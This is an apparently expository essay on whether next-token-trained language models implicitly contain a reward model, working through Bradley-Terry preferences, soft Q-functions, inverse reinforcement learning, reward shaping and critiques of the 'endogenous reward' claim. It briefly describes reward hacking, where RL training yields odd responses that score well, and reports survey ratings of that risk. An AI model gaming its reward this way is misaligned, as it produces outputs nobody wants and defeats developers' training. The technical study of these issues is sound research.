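# Do pretrained language models already contain a general reward model?

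## Reward models, next-token prediction and soft Q-functions

A reward model is a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, higher for better responses. To build one for a large language model, developers have people compare a limited set of responses and train the reward model to predict their choices. They then train the language model using the reward model's scores on far more text than anyone could read. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) claimed in *Generalist Reward Models* that these comparisons may be unnecessary, because any language model that has learned to predict the next token already contains a reward, which they call the endogenous reward. Their argument uses ideas from reinforcement learning, which studies how an agent can learn to act from rewards, and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behavior.

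### Learning a reward from preferences

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. The result is a base model. Developers then usually train it further on example conversations, a step called supervised fine-tuning, and after that many of them apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Annotators look at two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. A reward model R learns from these pairs, nearly always through the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

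P(A beats B) = σ(R(x, A) − R(x, B)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

Here x is the prompt and A and B are the responses. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being preferred, a 1-point lead gives it about 73%, and a 2-point lead about 88%. Training adjusts R to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing −log σ(R(x, winner) − R(x, loser)) over the dataset. Because the formula uses only differences between scores, adding 100 points to every response to a given prompt would not change any predicted preference, so the scores have no natural zero.

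In the last stage, the language model generates responses, and reinforcement learning makes those that score well more likely. Developers subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the model drifts from its fine-tuned starting point (the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two, times a coefficient β). Without the penalty, training tends to produce odd responses that score highly but that no one would like, a failure called reward hacking.

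*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) calls a reward model discriminative if it has a small scoring layer that outputs the reward directly, and generative if a language model acts as a judge, either by writing a verdict or through the probability it gives to an answer such as "Yes". Implicit reward models have no separate scorer, and the reward comes from how likely a language model is to generate the response. The best-known example is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. The survey adds that implicit methods are generally worse at scoring responses than models built for it.

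*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that human annotation costs $1.30 to $1.55 per sample, based on dividing the crowdworker bill for one earlier dataset, at least $60,000, by its 39,000 to 45,000 samples. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a lower cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per annotated pair, with each pair taking between ten seconds and five minutes. However, the whole effort took fewer than 20 trained annotators roughly nine months, so time may be a bigger constraint than money. Human labels are also noisy. *Human or Synthetic?* reports that when two of its authors judged the same 50 comparisons per task, they agreed on 80% of them for helpfulness and 60% for summarization, where chance agreement would be about 50%.

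Preference labels no longer have to come from humans, however. In the same study, a synthetic pair cost one or two cents, with one language model writing both responses and another choosing between them. At every budget where Banerjee and colleagues trained on both kinds of helpfulness data, up to $1,000, the synthetic data did at least as well. Human data overtook it only at $13,000, and only for two of the three base models. A method that needs no labels therefore saves a lot of money compared with human annotation, but rather little compared with AI annotation. Li and colleagues also object that the use of AI judges lacks a theoretical foundation and that the trained model can pick up the judge's stylistic quirks and biases.

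### Text generation as a decision process

Reinforcement learning describes its problems as Markov decision processes, which consist of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how an action changes the state, and a reward for each action in each state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. In text generation, the state is the context, which is the prompt plus everything generated so far. The action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the context. The language model is the policy because it gives the probability of each next token in a given context. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) use the example "The color of the sky". If the model picks "is", the new state is "The color of the sky is". The episode ends when the model produces an end token or reaches a maximum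 length.

This process differs from robotics or card games in two ways. First, its transitions are deterministic and known in advance. Appending "blue" to a given text always has the same result, so the equations below don't need to average over possible next states. Second, no reward function is given. A game of Go ends in a win or a loss, but a paragraph of advice has no comparable outcome to use as a reward. Sun and van der Schaar therefore treat text generation as a decision process whose missing reward function is to be learned from data.

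For each context s, a language model computes one real number f(s, a) for every token a in its vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

π(a|s) = exp(f(s, a)/α) / Σ exp(f(s, b)/α)

The sum runs over all tokens b, and α is a positive number called the temperature. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At α = 1 their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At α = 0.5 the distribution is sharper, with probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same probabilities, because a constant added to every logit in a context cancels in the fraction.

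The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so its log-likelihood is the sum of their logarithms. Next-token prediction trains the model to maximize this sum on the text in its dataset. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning share this objective, but pretraining uses web-scale text and fine-tuning uses a smaller set of good answers. In reinforcement learning this is called behavior cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, which trains a learner to make an expert's recorded decisions probable. Behavior cloning ignores the later effects of a mistake. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual objection that small errors can compound once the learner reaches states the expert never visited.

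### Soft Q-functions

An ordinary Q-function, Q(s, a), is the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. An agent that knows Q always takes the action with the highest value, whereas language models spread probability over many tokens. Entropy-regularized (or maximum-entropy) reinforcement learning accommodates this behavior by adding a bonus to the reward, equal to α times the entropy of the agent's policy in each state it visits. Entropy, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), is zero when the policy always takes the same action and largest when it takes all actions equally often. The soft Q-function is the analogue of Q for this new goal. It is the reward for the action plus the expected future rewards and entropy bonuses under the policy that is optimal for that goal.

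What does that best policy look like? In a given state the agent has to choose probabilities q(a) that maximize

Σ q(a) Q(s, a) + α H(q)

where H(q) is the entropy. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, works this out for α = 1, and the general case follows the same steps. Set the derivative with respect to each q(a) to zero, subject to the probabilities adding up to one. The result is that log q(a) equals Q(s, a)/α plus a constant, so the best policy is a softmax over the Q-values at temperature α. Put this policy back into the expression and the maximum comes out as

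V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α)

This is the soft value of the state. It approximates the largest Q-value, and is never below it or more than α times the logarithm of the number of actions above it. With Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, the soft value is 2.41 at α = 1 and 2.07 at α = 0.5. As α approaches zero, it falls to the maximum, 2, a limit that *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (2017) describes. The soft value also satisfies α log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), so the log-probability of an action measures how far its Q-value lies below the soft value, in units of α.

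Li and colleagues define the soft value in the same way, but three of their displayed formulas have the division by α outside the exponential, as α log(Σ exp(Q)/α), which must be a misprint. The two versions agree at α = 1, but for the three Q-values above and α = 0.5, the misprinted version gives 1.55, which is less than the largest of them.

Soft Q-values in neighboring states constrain each other. Write s′ for the context that results from appending a to s. Then

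Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

with V equal to zero once the response has ended. This is the soft Bellman equation for text. In its general form it multiplies V by a discount factor and averages over the possible next states, but a deterministic process of limited length needs neither. Given a reward r, one can solve the equation backward from the last token to the first, and there is exactly one solution.

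The same equation also runs the other way. Given Q, subtract:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′)

Garg and colleagues named this map the inverse soft Bellman operator and proved that, for a fixed policy, it pairs each Q-function with exactly one reward. The reward for a token is its Q-value in its context minus the soft value of the new context after the token is appended, which is computed from the Q-values of all possible next tokens. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) extended this one-to-one pairing to text, with no discount factor, under what they call mild assumptions. (Their Bellman equation has an extra term for the log-probability under a reference model, because RLHF penalizes departures from that model.) In related work that was not about finding rewards, *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) shows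 that models that generate token by token can be translated exactly into models that score whole sequences, and back, and that this translation is a special case of the soft Bellman equation.

The one-to-one mapping guarantees that any table of Q-values, good or bad, corresponds to some reward, so having a corresponding reward doesn't show that the Q-values are good. Rafailov and colleagues warn that the reward corresponding to an arbitrary set of logits may not be smooth or well behaved.

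### Why behavior doesn't settle the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from recorded behavior and looks for a reward under which that behavior would be optimal. It assumes that the demonstrator was close to optimal at something, and the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists this assumption among the premises of the endogenous reward. Even under this assumption, many different rewards fit the same behavior. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any recorded behavior.

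The maximum-entropy form removes that particular absurdity. It searches for the reward r that solves

max over r, min over π: E[expert's total r] − E[π's total r + entropy bonus]

For each candidate reward, the inner step finds the competing policy with the highest total of reward and entropy bonus. The outer step then changes the reward to improve the expert's total relative to that policy's. A flat reward can no longer explain every expert's behavior, because with a fixed response length it makes only one policy optimal, the one that picks tokens uniformly at random. Li and colleagues regard Bradley-Terry training as a sample-level version of this contest, with the rejected response as the competitor. The parallel is fair, but a person has looked at the rejected response in a preference dataset and turned it down, whereas demonstrations contain no rejected responses and the optimization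 has to produce the competitor.

A large ambiguity remains, because different reward functions can have the same optimal policy. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that one can take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, called a potential, and add Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of every step from s to s′ without changing the optimal policy. When these additions are summed along a response, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. Only two potentials are left, that of the final state, which is set to zero, and that of the prompt, which the policy cannot influence. Developers of game-playing and robotic agents use the theorem to add helpful intermediate rewards safely. A robot that gains a point for each step toward its target and loses nothing for stepping back can collect points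 forever by moving back and forth. If the points come from a potential, stepping back loses what stepping forward gained. Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless one knows more about the decision process, any other change to the reward except multiplying it by a positive constant may make a suboptimal policy look best.

The entropy-regularized case is similar. Kang shows that shaping the reward with a potential shifts all the soft Q-values of a state by the same amount, which the softmax cancels, so the policy doesn't change. He credits econometricians with the stronger result, from 2002, that two rewards produce the same policy in the same environment exactly when they differ by a potential. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives the corresponding characterization for entropy-regularized problems. For processes of limited length, *Fast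 Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires the potential to be zero at the end, and also allows the reward to take any value on actions the optimal policy never takes.

More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the reward remains ambiguous even if one knows the expert's probabilities perfectly. Those probabilities show how actions compare within one state, but not how much of an action's appeal comes from its immediate reward and how much from the value of the state it leads to. Extra information can resolve the ambiguity. Economists often fix the reward of one action in every state by assumption, as in a classic model of bus maintenance where the cost of a new engine is part of the specification. Cao and colleagues prove that demonstrations of the same reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determine it up to a constant.

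In a language model, the free potential is a constant c(s) that can be added to all the logits in a context s, and it can differ between contexts. Adding it changes no token probabilities, so it doesn't affect the next-token objective. But if the logits are treated as Q-values, it shifts the token reward given by the inverse soft Bellman operator by c(s) − c(s′), where s′ is the next context. Over a complete response, these shifts sum to c(prompt), provided every token's reward counts equally and the value after the end is fixed at zero. The difference in total reward between two complete responses to the same prompt therefore stays the same, but the reward of a single token or an unfinished response can take almost any value, depending on c.

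## The case that every language model already contains a reward model

Li and colleagues took most of the steps in their proof from IQ-Learn, an imitation learning method that Garg and colleagues developed for simulated robots and video games. By 2024, researchers had begun to treat the fine-tuning of language models as inverse reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues went further and argued that ordinary next-token prediction already solves an inverse reinforcement learning problem, so anyone with a model's logits can compute a reward from them without more training.

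### Earlier work on imitation and rewards

Implementing maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning directly takes a lot of computation, because every new candidate reward requires training another policy until it is optimal. Many practical methods instead train the policy and the reward together as opponents, but this training is often unstable. Garg and colleagues avoided these problems by learning only a soft Q-function, which determines both the best policy and the reward. This replaces adversarial training with ordinary maximization over one function. They proved that, with a suitable penalty on the reward, the maximization has a single solution.

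That penalty matters for what follows. When IQ-Learn works only from recorded demonstrations and penalizes squared rewards, it looks for the Q that minimizes

−E[Q(s, a) − V(s)] + k E[(Q(s, a) − γV(s′))²]

The averages run over the expert's recorded steps, γ is a discount factor, and k sets the strength of the penalty. At a temperature of 1, Q(s, a) − V(s) is the log-probability of the expert's action, so the first term alone is behavior cloning. The second term is the average squared reward. Adding a constant to all of a state's Q-values does not affect the first term but changes the second, so the penalty determines this constant, which can't be determined from the expert's behavior alone.

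Garg and colleagues tested the recovered rewards on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and found a correlation of 0.99 with the simulator's true reward. They caution that these rewards depend on how the environment responds to actions, which makes them hard to reuse in a different environment. This is less of a concern for text, where appending a token always works the same way.

*Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, 2024) applies the same framework to language models. Sun argues that demonstrations deserve more attention as training data because preference labels can be very noisy and the assumptions behind the Bradley-Terry formula may rarely hold. The paper shows that supervised fine-tuning minimizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the expert's distribution over whole responses to the model's. This divergence is very large if the model gives almost no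 probability to something the expert writes, so training spreads the model's probability over everything in the data. Minimizing the divergence in the reverse direction favors concentrating on a few good responses, but it requires the expert's probabilities, which are unknown. Sun therefore proposes training a second network to distinguish expert text from model text. The paper, which Sun labels as preliminary notes, doesn't extract a reward from the logits, and Sun considers recovering the expert's exact reward less important than producing good responses.

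Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues at Google DeepMind did extract rewards in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They rewrote the IQ-Learn objective as the usual log-likelihood plus a squared-reward penalty of strength λ, which reduces to ordinary supervised fine-tuning at λ = 0. They treated a pretrained model's logits as Q-values and continued training. They then computed each token's reward as Q(s, a) − γV(s′), summed the rewards over each response the model generated on the validation set, and measured the rank correlation between these totals and each task's standard metrics. These metrics measure overlap with a reference text for summarization (TLDR) and translation (WMT22), and whether the final answer is correct for grade-school math (GSM8k).

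| Task | Metric | Correlation with the IQ-Learn reward | Correlation at λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR | ROUGE-1 | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| TLDR | ROUGE-2 | 0.41 | −0.04 |
| TLDR | ROUGE-Lsum | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| WMT22 | BLEU | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| WMT22 | ChrF | 0.43 | −0.01 |
| GSM8k | Accuracy with calculator | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| GSM8k | Accuracy without calculator | 0.17 | 0.04 |

Wulfmeier and colleagues suspect that the math correlations are low because the metric depends only on the final answer. The IQ-Learn rewards in the table come from a version that mixed some of the model's own responses into the training data, at a ratio of 0.1. These responses gave the method weaker text to contrast with the expert's, and the researchers found them important for consistent correlations across tasks.

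The last column is only weak evidence against Li and colleagues, even though it covers λ = 0, the case they rely on. The correlations appear to pool responses to different prompts, and without the penalty each prompt contributes its own arbitrary constant, which can obscure differences in quality. Wulfmeier and colleagues themselves note that a model's initial logits need only reflect how tokens compare within one context, while the value of the context "can be arbitrarily inaccurate". Comparing responses to the same prompt would have removed the constant.

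### From inverse reinforcement learning to next-token prediction

Li and colleagues begin with the maximum-entropy contest between a reward and a policy. They treat the training text as a set of expert responses, each a sequence of contexts s₁, s₂, … and tokens a₁, a₂, …, where s₁ is the prompt. The objective is

max over r, min over π: average expert reward − E[π's total reward + entropy bonus]

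The first step is to solve the inner problem. For a fixed reward, the best competing policy is the softmax over that reward's soft Q-values. The highest total it can reach, including entropy bonuses, is by definition the soft value of the prompt. Putting this in place of the second term removes the policy from the problem:

max over r: average of [Σ r(sₕ, aₕ) − V(s₁)]

The sum runs over the tokens of a response, and the average runs over the responses in the data. This is still impractical because finding V(s₁) for a given reward means solving a reinforcement learning problem over every possible continuation of the prompt.

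Here Li and colleagues use the change of variable from IQ-Learn. Every reward corresponds to exactly one soft Q-function, so they can search over Q-functions instead and lose nothing. They replace each reward with Q(sₕ, aₕ) − V(sₕ₊₁):

max over Q: average of [Σ (Q(sₕ, aₕ) − V(sₕ₊₁)) − V(s₁)]

The soft value now needs no planning. It is the log-sum-exp of the Q-values in one context, which a computer can evaluate directly.

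The next step is the telescoping argument. Since V is zero after the end of a response, the soft value of the prompt equals the sum of its changes along the response:

V(s₁) = Σ (V(sₕ) − V(sₕ₊₁))

Substituting this sum for V(s₁) cancels all the V(sₕ₊₁) terms in the objective and leaves

max over Q: average of Σ (Q(sₕ, aₕ) − V(sₕ))

Q(s, a) − V(s) is α times the log-probability of a under the softmax policy. The objective is therefore α times the average log-likelihood of the training responses, which next-token prediction maximizes. It follows that if a model's probabilities are optimal for next-token prediction, its logits are an optimal solution to this inverse reinforcement learning problem (Li et al., Proposition 1).

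The proof takes only a few lines because the two objectives are the same function up to the factor α. They agree for any set of logits, so the equivalence doesn't depend on the model's size or on training having reached the optimum. Even a small, poor language model has a reward of this kind, though the quality of that reward depends on the text and on how well the model has learned it.

Li and colleagues leave out the penalty on the reward that IQ-Learn uses. Their objective then matches next-token prediction exactly, but its solution is no longer unique, because adding the same constant to all of a context's logits doesn't change the objective.

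Setting λ to zero in Wulfmeier and colleagues' formula also leaves plain maximum likelihood, so the mathematical connection was available a year earlier. Li and colleagues see two differences from that line of work, which learned rewards for particular tasks and trained further on human demonstrations. They want a general reward, and they take it from an existing model without further training.

### The endogenous reward

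If the logits f(s, a) are Q-values, the inverse soft Bellman operator turns them into a reward for each token:

r(s, a) = f(s, a) − α log Σ exp(f(s′, b)/α)

This is the endogenous reward. The sum runs over all tokens b that could follow in the next context s′, and the second term is zero once the response has ended. The reward takes little compute to calculate, because one pass of the model over the prompt and response gives the logits at every position without generating any text.

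Li and colleagues also write the reward in a second form, which they call the reward-shaping view:

r(s, a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′)

The first term is the token's log-probability, and the other two form a potential-based shaping term. When we sum over a whole response, the shaping terms cancel except for the soft value of the prompt, so the total is α log π(response|prompt) + V(prompt).

A small example with a vocabulary of three tokens and α = 1 shows that both forms give the same total reward. After the prompt, the logits are 2, 1 and 0, with a soft value of 2.41, and the response begins with the first token. In the new context, the logits are 3, 1 and 0, with a soft value of 3.17, and the response ends with the first token again. The reward is 2 − 3.17 = −1.17 for the first step and 3 − 0 = 3 for the second, where 0 is the soft value after the response ends. The total is 1.83. The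 log-likelihood of the response is −0.58, and adding the prompt's soft value of 2.41 also gives 1.83.

A response that ended with the second token instead would get a total of −0.17. The gap of 2 points equals the difference in log-likelihood, and the Bradley-Terry formula predicts from it that people would choose the first response about 88% of the time. The rewards of individual tokens are harder to interpret. The opening token gets a negative reward even though it was the most likely choice, because its reward also depends on the overall level of the logits in the next context, which training does not constrain.

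EndoRM, the scorer Li and colleagues use in their experiments, is a weighted version of this sum. It multiplies the reward of the h-th token by γ^(h−1) or a minimum weight β, whichever is larger. Their reason is that earlier tokens influence later ones. With γ = 0.95 and β = 0, the values they use for reinforcement learning, the 50th token gets about 8% as much weight as the first. The derivation has no such weights, and the shaping terms no longer cancel when the weights are unequal.

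### Generative verifiers as a special case

A generative verifier is a language model that scores a candidate answer by the probability that the model replies "Yes" to a question such as "Is the answer correct?" Li and colleagues present this scoring method as a special case of the endogenous reward, which would give it the theoretical foundation they say AI judges lack.

One can see the connection by treating the question, the candidate answer and the query about correctness as one prompt, and "Yes" as a single-token response. The endogenous reward of that response is α log P(Yes) plus the soft value of the prompt. For a given candidate answer, the soft value is the same for "Yes" and "No", so the difference between their rewards is α log(P(Yes)/P(No)).

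The fit is less exact when the verifier ranks two candidate answers, because each candidate produces a different prompt with its own soft value, and these values don't cancel. Ranking the answers by P(Yes) therefore uses only the log-probability part of the endogenous reward.

EndoRM and the generative verifier also score different text with the same model. EndoRM scores the tokens of the answer, so its score depends on how likely the model is to write that answer, while the verifier scores a verdict about the answer. A model could assign a low probability to a clumsy but correct proof and still put a high probability on "Yes" when asked whether the proof is correct. Li and colleagues use the generative verifier as a baseline for EndoRM in their experiments.

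### The expert behind the text

The derivation so far is algebra, so it would also apply to a model trained on nonsense. To show that the reward is useful, Li and colleagues assume that the training text comes from an expert whose policy is optimal, in the entropy-regularized sense, for some unknown true reward. If the expert prefers better responses and the model has learned the expert's probabilities, the model's reward is higher for better responses.

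This is easiest to accept for supervised fine-tuning, where developers pick good answers for the model to imitate. A base model instead learns from web text, which mixes careful explanations with advertising, mistakes and bad advice. Wulfmeier and colleagues make a similar distinction when they suggest extending their method to pretraining data, which they describe as less optimal and less representative of how people want a model to behave.

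Li and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that a reward model need only compare responses to the same prompt, so the prompt's unknown soft value cancels out. They also prove a bound on how far the resulting preferences can differ from those of the true reward. The bound depends on how closely the model matches the expert.

This deals with the missing zero point of the scores, but I think it does less to address doubts about the expert. If people repeat a misconception more often than they correct it, a model that has learned their habits accurately will also rank the misconception above the correction.

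A proponent could reply that web text also contains expert writing, and that a prompt calling for an expert's answer makes the model assign higher probability to such writing.

### What Li and colleagues conclude from it

The first conclusion is that developers can skip reward modeling and go straight from a pretrained or fine-tuned model to reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues would use existing preference data in pretraining or supervised fine-tuning, where it should make the model a better judge as well as a better writer. Preference data would still have some value, and the saving would come from not training and running a separate reward model.

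Li and colleagues also expect the reward to be easier to adapt. A conventional reward model reflects the pooled preferences of its annotators, and changing its standards requires retraining. The endogenous reward depends on the context, so an instruction at the start of the prompt changes the logits that follow and therefore the scores. To test this, they gave EndoRM four system prompts, for academic, business, literary and entertainment preferences, and each version was most accurate in its own field. In their discussion they call the instruction a "meta-question", a term that fits a generative verifier better than EndoRM, because EndoRM's prompt template contains an instruction, a query and a response but no question about quality.

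A third proposal concerns distillation, in which a small student model learns from a large teacher. Usually the student copies the teacher's outputs, or the teacher labels preference pairs that developers use to train a reward model. Li and colleagues suggest that the student write its own responses and receive a reward for every token from the teacher's logits, so that it learns what the teacher favors rather than only imitating its phrasing. This requires the teacher's logits for the whole vocabulary, because the soft value sums over all of them, so it won't work if outsiders can access only the teacher's text. By the shaping theorem, the arbitrary constants in the token rewards shouldn't change which student policy is best, but they could make the rewards a noisy training signal.

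The derivation also applies beyond text, to any model that generates tokens one at a time, including many systems for images, video and music. Li and colleagues consider this especially useful because human preferences in those media are harder and more expensive to collect.

They add a second theorem, on the advantage of training a model with its own reward, and report that this training improved results on math problems. They warn that it could amplify a model's existing biases, and suggest correcting for this with occasional feedback from people or fixed rules.

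### Publication and reception

The preprint's public record lists a single version, dated June 29, 2025, and no journal or conference publication. According to a footnote, the experiments are initial because of a lack of time, and future versions will include more results.

The 2026 survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* nevertheless reports the central claim as proven if the training data are near-optimal demonstrations and text generation is a deterministic decision process. It describes the endogenous reward as a way to obtain a reward for every token, across different domains, without training. The survey contains no independent test of the claim, and it cautions generally that many of the recent papers it covers have not been peer reviewed.

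The survey classifies the endogenous reward as a model-based reward, under potential-based shaping, and rates the risk of reward hacking for model-based rewards as medium. It rates the risk as high for self-rewards, where a model learns from its own feedback. One of its examples of a self-reward is log π(y|x), the log-probability that the base model assigns to a response. Yet this score and the endogenous reward always rank complete responses to the same prompt in the same order when all tokens are weighted equally.

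## The case that the extracted reward is the model's likelihood

Li and colleagues derive that, when all tokens are weighted equally, the endogenous reward ranks complete responses to the same prompt just as log-likelihood does. They add that a response which occurs often in the training data gets a higher likelihood and therefore a higher reward. On this reading, the endogenous reward is a new name for the log-likelihood, which anyone with access to a model can get by adding up log-probabilities.

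The soft values in the middle of a response cancel, which leaves a total reward of α log π(response|prompt) + V(prompt), and V(prompt) is the same for every response to a prompt. A benchmark that asks which of two responses is better would therefore give the endogenous reward and the log-likelihood the same accuracy, down to the last test item. (The cancellation assumes a soft value of zero after the end. Li and colleagues set all Q-values there to zero, which strictly makes the soft value α times the logarithm of the vocabulary size, but with equal weights this constant is the same for every response.)

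### One model, many token rewards

The rewards of individual tokens do differ from their log-probabilities, but it is difficult to get extra information from that difference. A model with only two tokens, A and B, and responses that are always two tokens long shows why. Let α = 1, and let the soft value be zero after the second token. The logits for A and B are (2, 0) at the start, (1, 1) after A and (0, 0) after B, which gives soft values of 2.127, 1.693 and 0.693.

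In the response AA, the first token's reward is 2 − 1.693 = 0.307 and the second's is 1 − 0 = 1, for a total of 1.307. This total equals the log-probability of AA, −0.820, plus the soft value at the start, 2.127.

Adding 5 to both logits after A leaves each token's probability there at 50%, so the model writes the same text as often as before. But the soft value after A rises to 6.693, which makes the first token's reward −4.693 and the second's 6. The total is still 1.307, but the opening A now looks like a serious mistake, when before it looked mildly good.

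The table shows these two versions and three more. All five have the same token probabilities and differ only in the offset, the constant added to the logits of each context.

| Choice of offsets | AA: first token | AA: second token | AA: total | BA: first token | BA: second token | BA: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original logits | 0.307 | 1.000 | 1.307 | −0.693 | 0.000 | −0.693 |
| 5 added after A | −4.693 | 6.000 | 1.307 | −0.693 | 0.000 | −0.693 |
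| Logits replaced by log-probabilities | −0.127 | −0.693 | −0.820 | −2.127 | −0.693 | −2.820 |
| All reward moved to the last token | 0.000 | 1.307 | 1.307 | 0.000 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| Smallest average squared reward | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.238 | −0.881 | −0.881 | −1.762 |

AA scores 2 points higher than BA in every row, as their log-probabilities require, but nothing else about the rewards stays fixed. The row with log-probabilities is especially hard to reconcile with the idea of a hidden token-level reward. Log-probabilities are valid logits, because the softmax turns them back into the same probabilities. Their soft value is zero in every context, so the endogenous reward of each token is its log-probability. Every token's reward from the same model therefore depends on whether a developer reads the outputs just before or just after normalization.

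The log-probability reward and the endogenous reward lead to the same optimal policy but different value functions. The soft value is zero everywhere under the log-probability reward and V(s) under the endogenous reward. Li and colleagues are right that the policy is the same, but they mistakenly say that the value function is too. Elsewhere they concede that the expert's true reward cannot be recovered even with full knowledge of the expert's policy.

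### Why next-token training doesn't settle the offsets

The next-token objective scores all five rows equally. IQ-Learn's penalty on squared rewards, which Li and colleagues leave out, would break the tie. Averaged over the model's own responses, it would select the last row, where both tokens of a response get the same reward. Without the penalty, Proposition 1 shows only that the logits are *a* solution, so Li and colleagues overstate the result when they describe the logits as representing "the optimal reward function".

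Because the construction works for any logits, even a network with random weights has an endogenous reward. If the network gives each of N tokens the same probability, the log-likelihood of a response is −log N times its length, so the endogenous reward is highest for the shortest response. A trained model has learned something about text, but its probabilities contain what the training objective makes it learn.

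Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025) ran into the missing offsets in *ShiQ* when they tried to use logits as Q-values to fine-tune language models with Q-learning, a family of methods that learns Q-values and chooses actions from them. They considered a case where the reward is zero everywhere and there is a penalty for departing from a reference model. The reference model is then already optimal, so training should not change it. But a loss built on the soft Bellman equation isn't zero at the reference model's logits. With no discounting, it is proportional to the squared differences between the soft values of successive contexts. In the two-token example, AA alone would contribute 0.434² + 1.693², or about 3.05.

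The first training updates would therefore mostly teach the model what Clavier and colleagues call the "missing value component", which wouldn't improve the text. They expect these updates would probably also push the model away from its reference. To avoid this, they rewrite the equation in terms of differences from the reference model's logits and soft values. They mention that Bellman-coder's developers had also found reference models a poor starting point for Q-values.

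This shows that there is no reason to expect a model's logits to be the correct Q-values for an independently chosen reward, even when that reward is zero. It doesn't refute the endogenous reward, because the logits are by definition the correct Q-values for the reward computed from them.

Training can also make the offsets useful. *Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better* (2022) calls them the softmax's "extra degree of freedom" and uses them to define an energy function that scores whole sequences. The method adds a training procedure, based on importance sampling, with a second objective that gives the offsets a meaning. The paper reports that the method reduced incoherence and the effects of accumulated errors on two language tasks and one image task.

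### The claim that normalization makes the reward unique

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *LC-ERD*, which proposes a method for improving a model's reasoning with its own endogenous reward. In an appendix, they argue that this reward is unambiguous because a language model has to normalize over its vocabulary at every step. They say this normalization anchors the free potential and makes the recovered reward the "unique minimal-norm reward" consistent with the data.

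The two-token model is a counterexample. The softmax divides by whatever sum the logits produce, so it gives normalized probabilities for all five rows of the table. The last row has the reward with the smallest norm, measured by the average square, and the original logits don't produce that reward. Chen and colleagues also correctly say that the logits determine the soft value up to a constant, but the data don't determine the logits.

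Their own formula for the gradient makes the problem plain. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit of token a in context s is

[π(a|s) − data probability of a in s] / α

Both sets of probabilities add up to one, so the derivatives of the loss with respect to a context's logits add up to zero. The loss therefore never pushes all of a context's logits up or down together. If a model had a separate logit for every token in every context, all starting at zero, gradient descent would keep the sum of each context's logits at zero, whatever the training text. The offsets would then be unique, but the starting point would determine them. In a real network, all contexts share the same parameters, so the offsets do move during training, as a side effect of learning the probabilities. They aren't random, but the objective doesn't train them to match the value of the text.

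Chen and colleagues also hypothesize that a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, can represent any Q-function. This doesn't help us choose between the rows of the table, because a network that flexible can represent all of them.

LC-ERD doesn't need a unique reward. It adds a shaping term to the endogenous reward. This term contains the same soft values with opposite signs, so they cancel at every token. This leaves the base model's log-probability plus a term for how the model's divergence from a "consensus" distribution changes from one step to the next. To build that consensus, the method samples 64 solutions to each problem and keeps those whose final answers pass a check by a verifier or against known correct answers. LC-ERD therefore has outside information about correctness. Chen and colleagues write that the endogenous reward mainly measures statistical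 likelihood, and they call the resulting tendency to reward plausible but invalid reasoning "mimetic bias".

On MATH, a set of competition problems, the reported success rate is 46.2% for the 72-billion-parameter base model, 53.9% after training with EndoRM and 65.2% with LC-ERD. LC-ERD's rate drops to 58.4% without the consensus-based potential and to 52.5% without dividing solutions into separately credited steps. EndoRM, as Li and colleagues define it, never checks an answer, so the 11-point gap between the two methods is weak evidence about what logits contain. LC-ERD also scores 91.2 for logical consistency against 62.4 for EndoRM, but this metric measures agreement with the consensus that LC-ERD trains toward. Another proof in the appendix, that checking final answers removes the bias from the reward, assumes that correct answers come only from valid reasoning, but the main text includes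 a solution that reaches the correct answer because two errors cancel out.

### Evidence that the offsets carry some information

Training might give the offsets a meaning by accident, although nothing in the objective does. The best evidence for this comes from research on detecting errors. *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models* (Minut, Dewidar and Masi, 2026) compares the logit of the token a model has just chosen with the log-sum-exp of the logits at the next step. At α = 1, the difference between these two quantities is the token's endogenous reward.

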